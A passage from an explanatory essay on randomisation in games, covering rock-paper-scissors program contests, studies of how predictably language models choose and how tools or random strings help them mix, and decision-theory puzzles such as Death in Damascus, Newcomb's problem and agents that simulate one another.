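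For *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues collected 43 programs from these contests and ran every pairing 1,000 times. Greenberg, which won the second contest in 2000 with an extended version of Egnor's method, did best, averaging 288 points a match, or 0.29 a round. No program beat it by more than about 4 points a match on average. Iocaine Powder averaged 255 points a match, and the worst program lost an average of 648.

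The same tournament included a program that played at random. Its most successful opponent beat it by an average of 1.2 points in 1,000 rounds, which is no more than the luckiest of 42 opponents should manage by chance. Even programs that won hundreds of points against the rest of the field gained essentially nothing against this one. A high score in such a contest shows that a program is good at exploiting predictable opponents, but it is not evidence that the program could beat a good randomiser.

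Tim Dierks submitted a program called Nostradamus, which beat the contest's random player by reverse-engineering the contest software's random-number generator instead of looking for habits in the player's moves. It won every round. The generator used a fixed rule to calculate its pseudorandom numbers from a short starting seed, so anyone who could reconstruct its state could calculate the next move. Billings congratulated Dierks and kept Nostradamus out of the official event.

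Lanctot and colleagues also measured how predictable each program was. They trained a neural network on each program's matches and had it predict the program's next move from the last 20 rounds. Random play would make it right a third of the time. For the programs that people had entered in the contest, it was right between 48% and 94% of the time. If the wrong predictions are split evenly between the other two moves, a player who is right with probability q gains

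q − (1 − q)/2 = (3q − 1)/2

a round, because half of the mistakes lead to ties and half to losses. So the least predictable entrant would still lose about 0.22 a round to a player with that network, and the most predictable would lose 0.91. This assumes that the program's behaviour wouldn't change when it started losing, and many of the programs are designed to change.

The network could also partly predict programs it had not been trained on. Lanctot and colleagues trained it on matches between 30 of the programs and tested it on matches between the other 13. It was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the programs it had trained on. The programmers had worked independently but evidently had similar ideas, so a predictor trained on some programs has an advantage against new opponents.

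Learning programs faced the usual trade-off between safety and exploitation. One that DeepMind's researchers had designed to converge on an equilibrium was hard to exploit, but lost between 5 and 10 points a match on average. Another, trained partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself, averaged 258 points and lost at most 11 a match to any one of the 43. It averaged slightly more than Iocaine Powder but was a little easier to exploit. Chinchilla, a large language model with no special training for the game, averaged 201 points. The researchers showed it the moves so far, asked it to predict the opponent's next one and played whatever beat its prediction.

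### Can a language model follow a stated probability?

A language model draws each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, yet it can still be bad at randomising its answers when asked. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. When the probability was 45%, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 separate requests. All eight models went from almost never answering "1" to almost always doing so as the stated probability passed 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature, a setting that makes its draws more varied, had almost no effect.

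The models' habit of always picking the likelier option is the opposite of the matching that people tend to do when they guess cards.

When Yang and Zhang asked models for two answers in the same reply, the second tended to make up for the first. With a 49% chance of "1", the models almost always answered "0" and then "1". When asked for ten answers with a 15% chance of "1" each, most models gave exactly one "1" far more often than the 35% of the time expected from independent draws. The totals looked about right, but anyone who had seen the first few answers could have made a good guess at the rest.

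Foster found the same thing in newer models in November 2026. He tested three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three that he could run on his own computers (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). The models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities from 1% to 99%, and could reason before answering. In the 960 decisions where one letter was more likely, following the instructions would have meant choosing the other about 166 times. Haiku and Gemini never did, and Luna did six times.

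Showing the models their earlier choices made their sequences balanced but not random. In sequences of ten choices between equally likely letters, five of the six models switched letters 80% to 99% of the time. If these models played matching pennies this way, an opponent who always expected a switch would gain between 0.6 and 0.98 a round on average. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas about 12 would if the letters were chosen by coin toss.

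A tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 mostly solved the problem. The models had to decide how to use the number. All six called the tool for nearly every decision and usually followed the obvious rule, such as choosing the first letter if the number was below the stated probability. With the tool, Haiku chose the less likely letter 179 times, Luna 178 and Gemini 168.

### Language models at matching pennies

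A player in a real game also has to work out which probabilities to use, and nobody tells them to randomise. Foster tested models on this with Goeree and Holt's game. He told each model that it was playing once against "another participant" and listed the prizes, though nobody received any money. He varied the order of the actions and the letters that stood for them, and started a new conversation for every decision.

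With k at 8 and no tool, the six models in Row's position played Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. Equilibrium requires 50%, and Goeree and Holt's human subjects had played Top 96% of the time. With k at 2, the models' choices matched the equilibrium on average only because Foster had varied the order of the actions. Gemma 4 chose whichever action came first in all 1,440 of its replies. O'Neill's subjects had also matched the equilibrium on average while making predictable individual choices.

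Foster read a sample of the models' explanations. In many, the model calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then justified a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action would do no harm in a single game against an opponent who was mixing in equilibrium, but Gemma 4 chooses Top every time somebody asks.

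Other replies followed something like Kadane and Larkey's advice. They included an estimate that Column would play Left more than one time in eight, which makes Top the best choice. The accuracy of this estimate depended on the opponent. As Column, Haiku played Left 16.7% of the time, so Top would have been right against it. Gemini never played Left, so Top would have earned half as much as Bottom against it.

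Foster then gave the models the random-number tool, without telling them to use it. He also calculated what an opponent could earn by exploiting them. For each version of the prompt, he used half of a model's replies to find the opponent's best action and measured how well that action did against the other half. The table shows the opponent's gain over the equilibrium payoff, averaged over both positions and all the prizes.

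| Model | Top at k = 8, no tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

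Haiku used the tool in nearly every decision, and Foster's opponent could no longer make a clear profit from Haiku or Luna. Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7% when k was 4 or 8, so it mostly stopped randomising when the prize was large. Nemotron used the tool almost all the time and played Top about half the time, as it should. But in Column's position it chose the wrong probabilities, playing Left in about 31% of replies when k was 8 instead of 12.5%, so an opponent could still exploit it despite the random draws.

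This opponent had one big advantage, since it had seen other replies to exactly the same prompt, but for the commercial models it needed only five replies to each version. Anyone can send a commercial model the same question repeatedly, so somebody who expects to face a copy of it could practise beforehand. Foster leaves open whether an opponent could learn as much during a game, with the model reacting. The clear profits all came from models that declined the tool or chose the wrong probabilities, so they are not evidence that anyone can outguess a model that mixes correctly.

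Famous games are also difficult to use as tests of language models because the models may recognize them. In Row's position, Gemini named Goeree and Holt's paper in two of the ten explanations that Foster read.

### Choosing to randomise

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In its game, two players each have seven horses, with speeds from 1 to 7, and each player enters one horse per race until all have run. The faster horse earns its player a point, and each player gets half a point for a tie. If the opponent picks horses at random, each of a player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's seven, so every order scores 3.5 points on average. Picking at random is therefore an equilibrium strategy, though this isn't obvious from the rules.

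Before every race, Yang's software privately suggested a random horse to each model, so a model could randomise by accepting the suggestion. The weaker of the five models mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt told them that random play was the equilibrium. One of them kept using its fastest horses early and never adapted. The stronger models accepted more suggestions after being told about the equilibrium, particularly against each other. Against weaker models, they stopped choosing randomly, exploited their opponents' patterns and usually won. Each pair of models played only ten contests, so the results are a rough guide.

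Other models have been much worse at spotting patterns. Zheng and colleagues had six language models from 2024 and 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs. One program repeated its own move after a win and copied its opponent's last move after a loss. The other repeated its own move after a loss and copied its opponent's last move after a win. A player who worked out a program's rule could predict its next move after every round that wasn't a tie.

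Against the first program, the models won an average of 4.5 more rounds than they lost, while people won 2.0 more. Against the second, people won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models lost 6.4 more than they won. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, did worst, losing 20 more than it won. Several language models lost to these two programs even though the programs were almost completely predictable, so an opponent's failure to exploit a player is weak evidence that the player is unpredictable.

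### Why language models are so predictable

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is training on problems with a single correct answer, which rewards a model for always giving the most likely answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the original version of Meta's Llama 3.1, called the base model, with aligned models, which are versions trained further to follow instructions and behave safely.

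When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7, while the base models spread their answers much more evenly. Each model also played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that saw the model's probabilities for its next move, but not the move itself, and always countered the most likely one. A player who chose each move with equal probability would have broken even on average.

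In every hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's aligned version lost 50 more than it won. In a game of hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, the opponent would catch a random hider about 14% of the time. It caught the larger base model 24.5% of the time and Meta's aligned version 69%. The aligned models became more predictable after winning or tying a round of rock-paper-scissors than after losing one, which West and Potts compare to people gaining confidence from a good result.

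Because the compared models all started from the same base model, the later training must account for the difference. But it isn't only a matter of rewarding correct answers. One version had learned only by imitating example replies, and it was also more predictable than the base model, though usually less so than the other aligned versions. The base models weren't good randomisers either, since they lost to an opponent that a fair three-sided die would have held to a draw. (No real opponent is likely to have such direct access to a player's probabilities, so these figures exaggerate what a model would lose in practice.)

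### Making randomness out of text

Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, found a way to make language models randomise without a tool. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then use the string to make its choice. A common method is to add up the numerical codes of the characters, divide by the number of options and use the remainder. For a coin toss, an even total might mean heads and an odd total tails.

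This works because adding up many slightly biased numbers removes most of the bias. Suppose each character has an even code 70% of the time, independently of the others. A toss based on one character would come up heads 70% of the time. With ten characters, the chance of an even total is

(1 + 0.4¹⁰)/2,

or about 50.005%. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for choices among more options, and another for strings whose characters depend on one another, provided that no character is too predictable from the ones before it.

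Five models used the method on several tasks. When they had to choose heads 30% of the time and tails 70%, the method brought them between 85% and 98% closer to the right distribution, by a standard measure of distance. Two models that reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, came close to matching a pseudorandom generator on most tasks. But the method requires some arithmetic, which small models often get wrong. A model can also spoil the result by taking a shortcut, such as using only the first character of a string that nearly always starts the same way.

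Misaki and Akiba also tested the method at rock-paper-scissors, against ten strong programs designed to exploit patterns. Each match lasted 100 rounds, and the programs could see all the earlier moves while the language model couldn't. The model lost consistently when it chose freely. It did better when told to choose randomly, but the programs still found patterns. With the random string, its average score was close to zero, which was about the best it could do without seeing the programs' moves.

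## Facing a better predictor

Sometimes a predictor makes its prediction and acts on it before the agent chooses. The agent can then try to randomise or refuse to play. If the two share some interests, the agent can also deliberately make itself easy to predict.

### Death in Damascus

In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a traveller who meets Death in Damascus. Death says they have an appointment tomorrow in the city written in his book, which is either Damascus or Aleppo. The traveller will die if he is in that city tomorrow, and live for many more years if he isn't. Death wrote the entry long ago and can't change it, but he is very good at predicting where people will go.

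If the traveller decides to stay, he has strong evidence that staying is fatal and Aleppo is safe, but if he sets off for Aleppo, he has equally strong evidence that he should have stayed. The online article *Death in Damascus* notes that this can send some decision theories into an infinite loop.

Arif Ahmed's 2014 paper "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant to the story. For a small fee, the merchant will toss a fair coin and tell the traveller the result, so that he can go to Aleppo on heads and stay in Damascus on tails. Death can foresee whether the traveller will buy the toss, but not how the coin will land. A traveller who picks a city himself will almost certainly die, while one who buys the toss has an even chance of surviving. Ahmed and many others think it is obviously right to buy the toss.

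Causal decision theory, which most philosophers in the field prefer, values an act only by what it causes. The traveller can't change what Death has written, so the theory uses a single probability, p, that Death will be in Damascus, whatever the traveller does. Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, sets the value of surviving at 10 and of dying at 0. Evidential decision theory instead asks how likely the traveller is to survive, given that he has made a particular choice. If the fee is d and Death is right about 99% of the people who pick a city, the two theories value the options like this:

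| | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 10p | 0.1 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10(1 − p) | 0.1 |
| Buy the toss | 5 − d | 5 − d |

On the causal theory, Aleppo is worth 5 or more if p is at least one half, and Damascus is worth more than 5 if p is lower, so the toss is never the best option, however small the fee. This is the earlier averaging argument against coins with a fee added. The evidential theory, however, recommends paying any fee below 4.9, which is nearly half the value of the traveller's life.

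In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) accept the case as a counterexample to the causal theory. They propose functional decision theory, in which an agent reasons as if its choice also determined what any accurate model of the agent would do. They acknowledge that a full version would need a way to work out what would follow if something logically impossible were true, which they leave to future work.

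### Can indecision replace the coin?

The traveller's estimate of p should change as he makes up his mind. If he starts leaning towards Damascus, Death is more likely to be there, so Aleppo looks better and he begins to lean the other way. Some causal decision theorists therefore have him shift gradually towards whichever option looks best, recalculating after every step. Lu shows that he can settle only when he is equally inclined towards each city and certain not to buy the toss. Something other than reasoning then has to break the tie. In Harper's words, the agent "will have reasoned himself into becoming a chance device", which gives him the coin's even chance of survival without the fee. Lu adds that the traveller could flip the penny he was about to pay the merchant.

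This works only if Death can't foresee how the tie will break. Schwarz (2017), in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, compares the average results for a causal theorist who stays undecided and an evidential theorist who buys the toss when it helps:

| What Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
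| Only the tie-break | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can foresee how the traveller will break a tie but not how the coin will land. Schwarz thinks the causal theory then recommends nothing. A traveller who knows he is torn also knows that Death has foreseen how he will break the tie, so any definite choice looks better than staying torn. But a traveller who is certain to buy the toss should think Death equally likely to be in either city. Walking straight to Aleppo then seems to offer the same even chance of avoiding Death for free.

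Schwarz, who favours the causal theory, admits that this is awkward but finds it somewhat appealing. Suppose the merchant charges the traveller both his arms. A traveller who is sure he will pay can see that if he went straight to Aleppo instead, he would have an even chance of surviving with his arms. But if he acts on this thought, Death has probably foreseen it.

Lu doubts that Death could have this combination of powers. Death might predict people from their past behaviour, but the traveller has never been in this situation before, so his past may be a poor guide. Death might also simulate the traveller's reasoning, but Lu argues that this would reveal only that the traveller reaches a perfect tie, not which city he then chooses. If the traveller breaks ties by some fixed habit, however, such as choosing the city that comes first in the alphabet, Death could discover his choice by running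 the simulation to the end, even if the traveller didn't know it in advance. Lu's objection is therefore strongest for travellers who have private randomness in their heads, and the experiments on matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors suggest that few people have much of it.

Lu also argues that the coin appeals to people because they have a different situation in mind. Imagine a goalkeeper who saves 99% of penalties by watching each kicker's muscles and face. A coach offers the kicker a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. The kicker should use it, because it makes the goalkeeper's information worthless. Now imagine that the goalkeeper predicts the kick when the kicker steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes, and still saves 99%. Lu thinks the gadget would now scar the kicker without helping him, since the goalkeeper has already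 chosen a side.

But kickers who used the gadget would score about half the time even against this goalkeeper, while the others would score 1% of the time. Lu accepts that causal decision theorists will do badly against Death if the case is possible and they can't randomise for free, but compares them to card players with a bad hand. The two sides now agree about who survives, but disagree about whether that makes the survivors' choice rational.

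### Choices that are evidence

Death seems different from the weather because he has a mind. The philosopher Edward McClennen held that playing against other rational agents requires a different kind of rationality than gambling against nature does. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, replied that the difficulty arises whenever a choice is evidence about circumstances it can't affect, which can happen without an opponent.

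In his deliberately far-fetched example, smoking causes cancer only in people with a certain gene, which also makes them reckless enough to smoke. Deciding to smoke is therefore evidence of having the gene, which is a reason to stop, while deciding not to smoke is evidence of lacking it, which suggests that smoking would be safe. As with the traveller, each decision gives a reason to reverse it, although the gene can't predict anything.

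Gibbard then lets people choose a probability of smoking, and assumes that those who choose a higher one are more likely to have the gene. Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, every smoker with the gene gets cancer, and the chance of having the gene equals the chosen probability. Someone who chooses 10% then values smoking at 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, the same as not smoking. At any lower probability, smoking looks better, and at any higher one, not smoking does. So 10% is the only probability that people have no reason to change once they've chosen it. But they also have no reason to prefer it to simply smoking or simply abstaining, the same problem as with Row's equilibrium mixture. Gibbard was unsure what to make of this and wondered whether the smoker might have no ideally rational choice.

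McClennen had also objected to the assumption that a rational opponent will foresee whatever a player decides. He thought it implied that players should choose as if they were moving first. Two drivers speeding towards each other would then both drive straight on, each expecting the other to foresee this and swerve, and they would crash.

Gibbard agreed that this would be foolish but denied that it follows. A driver may believe that if he is going to drive straight on, the other driver expects it, but he can't conclude that if he *were* to drive straight on, the other driver would have expected it. Gibbard compared the driver to someone who has won prizes of $58 and $67 and must mark the correct total on a multiple-choice form to collect them. A winner who is good at arithmetic can believe that if they are going to arrive at $130, $130 is right. But that belief gives them no reason to mark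 $130, because the total is $125 whatever they mark.

A causal decision theorist can say that the traveller makes the same mistake if his reason for buying the toss is that people who buy it tend to survive. But the comparison is imperfect, because the prizewinner can add up the two numbers before choosing, while the traveller's best evidence about where Death will be is his own decision.

### Randomising in Newcomb's problem

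Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the most famous case of a choice that is evidence about something it can't affect. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. A participant can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Earlier, a reliable predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the participant to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The causal theory recommends taking both boxes, because that adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds. The evidential theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do that usually leave with a million. It recommends this as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

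Nozick discouraged coin tosses by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises. Neal (2026) thinks this is as odd as penalising anyone who uses logarithms, and shows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that randomising can be the best choice.

Neal argues that a participant should take both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics about similar people. But he thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He assumes that the simulated participant would also be conscious, could not tell that it was a simulation, and would want the real participant to win.

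With one simulation, a participant has an even chance of being the simulated one, whose choice determines whether the opaque box gets the million. Taking one box instead of two gains $1 million if the participant is simulated and loses $1,000 if the participant is real. On average it gains

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500,

so even the causal theory recommends taking one box.

Now suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes with the majority. The real participant and the three simulated ones each take one box with probability p, using separate random draws. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability 3p² − 2p³, so the real participant wins an average of

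1,000,000(3p² − 2p³) + 1,000(1 − p).

This is highest when p is about 0.99983, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If only one simulated participant takes both boxes, the other two outvote it and the million is safe. The million is lost only if at least two take both boxes, which is so unlikely that occasionally trying for the extra $1,000 is worth the risk.

The average gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it would be larger if the transparent box held more money. If it held $100,000, participants should take both boxes about 1.7% of the time, for an average gain of about $843.

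Randomising helps because it lets people who reason in exactly the same way make different choices. The forgetful professor had a similar reason to randomise when she couldn't tell which barn she was passing. The participant isn't randomising to conceal anything, since the predictor can know p without reducing the gain.

### An offer to refuse

Death's traveller has to be in one city or the other, but a buyer can turn down a bad offer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that the causal theory recommends accepting at an expected loss. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer wouldn't take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

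Whichever box the buyer takes, it has only a 25% chance of holding money. Buying therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25), so the buyer should decline, as the evidential theory recommends.

The causal theory values each box by the chance that it is full, whatever the buyer is about to do. Let p₀ be the buyer's probability that the seller predicted no purchase, and let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that she predicted box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be one half or more. Buying that box seems to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average, so the buyer takes it. Once the buyer has paid, the purchase is evidence that the seller predicted it, and the buyer expects the box to be empty.

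The seller can even guarantee a profit. Suppose she makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who knows they will follow the causal theory on Tuesday expects to lose $0.25 then, so paying $0.20 to avoid that loss seems a good deal. Refusing both offers would have cost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a modified theory in which the buyer plans for both days at once. Planning this way saves the $0.20 but makes no difference if the seller offers the boxes without first offering to cancel.

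The seller can profit even if she is right less than 75% of the time. The causal theory always recommends buying a box, so she could predict which one half the time by guessing. Suppose she is right 55% of the time and puts in $2.10 instead of $3. The buyer expects to gain at least 0.5 × 2.10 − 1 = $0.05 but loses an average of 1 − 0.45 × 2.10, or about $0.055. Many people are predictable enough for a seller to reach this accuracy. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost.

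Defenders of the causal theory can reply that the buyer should toss a coin. If the seller has filled one box, a buyer who tosses a coin in private picks that box half the time and gains $0.50 on average. But the standard theory never gives the buyer a strict preference for tossing a coin. At most, the buyer is indifferent between the boxes and may settle every tie by taking box 1, which the seller can predict.

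Some versions of the theory also require that a choice still look best to someone who knows they are about to make it. Buying either box fails this test, because the money is then probably in the other one. Declining also fails, because both boxes are then probably full, so only the coin toss passes.

The seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, so that the toss fails the test too. She only has to foresee that the buyer will toss a coin, not how it will land. Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the decision to toss a coin should be as predictable as any other, though this seller may seem as arbitrary as Nozick's predictor. They want a decision theory that also gives good advice to predictable agents, such as AI systems controlled by a computer program.

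A buyer who gets the offer many times might learn to decline it, depending on what the buyer keeps track of. Suppose the buyer takes each box 50 times, and the seller always fills one box and is right 75% of the time. Each box will have been full in about 50 of the 100 sales, so a buyer who counts how often each box was full will keep believing that a purchase is worth $0.50. A buyer who counts only the boxes they bought will find that about 25 of the 100 were full, and will stop buying. But that buyer has dropped the assumption that made the offer look attractive, namely that the prediction is independent of the choice.

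Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest a way for the buyer to decline without giving up the causal approach. The buyer could apply the worst-case rule from the layover example to several sets of probabilities, including one in which box 1 is probably empty and one in which box 2 is. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so the buyer declines. The same rule still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

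### Being predictable on purpose

The buyer loses whatever the seller gains by predicting the buyer. But when both sides can gain from cooperation, an agent may want to be predicted. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob sends a robot to ask Alice for a loan of $100,000. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's, in thousands of dollars.

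| | Robot cooperates | Robot betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If Alice trusts the robot, Bob earns more by having it betray her. She knows this, so she walks out and neither of them gains anything.

Now suppose Bob shares the robot's specification, and Alice can pay 2 to simulate the robot and find out exactly what it will do. If she always did this, Bob would always send a robot that cooperates. But then she could save the fee by trusting the robot without simulating it, and Bob would be tempted to send one that betrays her.

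An earlier paper, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), gives a method for finding the equilibrium. If the robot betrays Alice with probability d, blind trust is worth 20(1 − d) − 100d to her. Simulating is worth 20(1 − d) − 2, because she walks out if she sees that the robot would betray her. The two are equal when d is 2%. If Alice simulates with probability s and otherwise trusts blindly, Bob earns 20 from a robot that cooperates and 100(1 − s) from one that betrays. These are equal when s is 80%. In this equilibrium Alice averages 17.6 and Bob averages 20, so both do better than if she had walked out.

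Making simulation cheaper wouldn't lead Alice to use it more. At a price of 1, she would still simulate 80% of the time, because that rate makes Bob indifferent between the two robots. But he would betray her only 1% of the time. There is also still an equilibrium in which nobody gains. If Bob's robots nearly always betray people, Alice has no reason to pay for a simulation.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in zero-sum games, the option to simulate the other player can benefit only the simulator. In some other games, it benefits only the simulated player, much as a driver in a game of chicken can gain by visibly locking the steering wheel.

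### When private randomness gets in the way

Suppose instead that the robot has private randomness. By simulating it, Alice can predict the distribution but not the move. A robot that always cooperates is then no longer Bob's best choice. Alice would still trust one that cooperated 99% of the time, and Bob would profit from the occasional betrayal. If the robot cooperates with probability q, trusting it is worth

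20q − 100(1 − q)

to Alice. This is positive as long as q is above 100/120, or about 83%, so Bob can lower q almost that far without losing her trust.

At 83%, Alice gains nothing from trusting the robot and can't recover the 2 she spent to simulate it. At 85% she would break even. But she has already spent the 2 by the time she decides whether to trust the robot, so Bob has no reason to stop at 85%. Alice foresees this, so she doesn't simulate. Bob then has no reason to send a robot that ever cooperates, and she walks out.

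Private randomness protects a player in matching pennies, but here Bob loses the 20 he could have averaged without it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that predicting the distribution also fails to help both players in a broad class of games where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before replying.

Simulation helps again if Alice can partially trust the robot. For example, she could secretly register her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot can't tell how much she trusts it. With partial trust, Alice and Bob each gain 10 if the robot cooperates, but if it betrays her, she loses 25 and Bob gains 25.

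Bob can no longer lower q to 83%, because Alice switches from full to partial trust if q falls below 75/85, or about 88%. At 88%, Bob earns about 29 if Alice trusts the robot fully but only about 12 if she trusts it partially, so he doesn't go any lower. Alice averages about 5.9 from fully trusting this robot, which more than covers the cost of simulating it.

Betrayal remains a threat, since Alice would have no reason to simulate if Bob always sent the same robot. When simulating lowers Alice's payoff by 2, in one equilibrium Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and one that always betrays her the other 8%. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise partially trusts the robot without simulating it. She averages about 3.4 and Bob about 17.2.

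Private randomness can also protect cooperation. In another example from Kovařík and colleagues, Bob must keep his profits in a password-protected account. If Alice could predict his every move, she could predict the password and steal the money, so he would refuse to work with her. If she can predict only the distribution of his moves, a randomly generated password keeps his money safe, and she can still check how often his robot betrays people.

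## Why no agent can predict every opponent

Alice could learn about Bob's robot by simulating it because the robot wasn't simulating her. To avoid relying on luck at all, an agent would have to predict every opponent's moves, including those of opponents who are trying to predict the agent's moves. That is logically impossible, no matter how much the agent knows or how fast it thinks.

### Holmes and Moriarty

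The economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem in 1928 with a scene from Arthur Conan Doyle's story *The Final Problem*. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing Professor Moriarty on a train from London to Dover, where he can catch a boat to the Continent. The train stops at Canterbury on the way. Holmes sees Moriarty on the platform as the train leaves London and expects him to hire a faster one. If Holmes goes on to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting for him, so he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can work this out and stop at Canterbury too, so Holmes should stay on the train, unless Moriarty has thought of that as well.

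Morgenstern criticised economists for assuming that everyone in a market has perfect foresight. If two opponents both had it, he argued, neither could ever decide what to do, because each decision would depend on a forecast of the other. Being cleverer would just take them further along this chain of reasoning, which only an arbitrary decision could end. When Morgenstern presented this problem in Vienna in the 1930s, the mathematician Eduard Čech told him that von Neumann had already solved it.

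When von Neumann and Morgenstern assigned Moriarty payoffs for the chase in their 1944 book, they counted it as a draw if Holmes gets off the train early while Moriarty races to Dover.

| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

If Moriarty goes to Dover with probability m, his average payoff is 150m − 50 if Holmes goes there too and 100 − 100m if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. Both equal 40 when m is 60%. By the same method, Holmes should get off at Canterbury 60% of the time. The two men then end up in the same place 48% of the time, so Holmes has only a 52% chance of avoiding Moriarty. In the story, each man does what the solution makes more likely. Holmes gets off at Canterbury, and Moriarty's train continues toward Dover.

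Mixing ends the regress because each man can work out the other's probabilities without giving the other a reason to change them. They still can't both predict which move the other will make.

### Programs that predict each other

Mixing requires a source of chance. Without one, a computer program always does the same thing in the same circumstances. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, imagine two such programs playing matching pennies, each with unlimited computing power and a copy of the other's code. Suppose each predicts the other correctly. If the guesser shows heads, its opponent foresees this and shows tails. But the guesser foresees the tails and shows tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it shows heads. The same contradiction arises, with the sides swapped, if the guesser shows tails. At least one program must therefore fail to predict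 the other.

The obvious way to predict a program is to run it. If both players try this, the guesser runs a copy of its opponent, which runs a copy of the guesser, and so on forever, and neither player ever shows a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who wrote that a machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while also playing the game.

No program can predict all the others, either. Take any program F that reads another program's code and predicts heads or tails. Somebody can then write a program D that does the following:

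1. Run F on D's own code.
2. If F predicts heads, show tails.
3. If F predicts tails, show heads.

A standard technique lets a program contain a description of itself. If F makes a prediction about D, the prediction is wrong. If F runs forever without making one, it fails to predict D. In 1936 Alan Turing used this kind of reasoning, called a diagonal argument, to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

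The opponent D needs only the predictor F's code, a few extra lines and slightly more computing time than F, so a simple opponent can defeat a very sophisticated predictor. Another predictor may be able to predict D by running it, but somebody can write a version of D to defeat that predictor too. If F makes its predictions partly at random, D can calculate which side F is less likely to predict and show that side, so F will be right at most half the time.

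*The IMP game* (Brand and Dowe, 2016) studies matching pennies played forever by programs that always give an answer. The players may choose their programs at random before the first round but can't use randomness after that. Suppose the guesser's opponent has secretly picked a program from a list of a million. The guesser can assume that the opponent is using the first program on the list and move to the next one after every mistake. Eventually it reaches the right program and wins every round from then on. If it instead follows the majority prediction of the programs that still fit the opponent's moves, it will make at most 19 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those programs.

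Even if the opponent chooses its program at random from an infinite list, some finite part of the list will include its choice 99% of the time, and the guesser can prepare for that part. The opponent can use the same method against the guesser by showing the opposite of whatever the guesser predicts. Each player can therefore win almost every round against any given strategy of the other, so the game has no equilibrium. To be safe in a long game, a player needs to make a new random choice every round, because the opponent can learn a program that was chosen at random only once.

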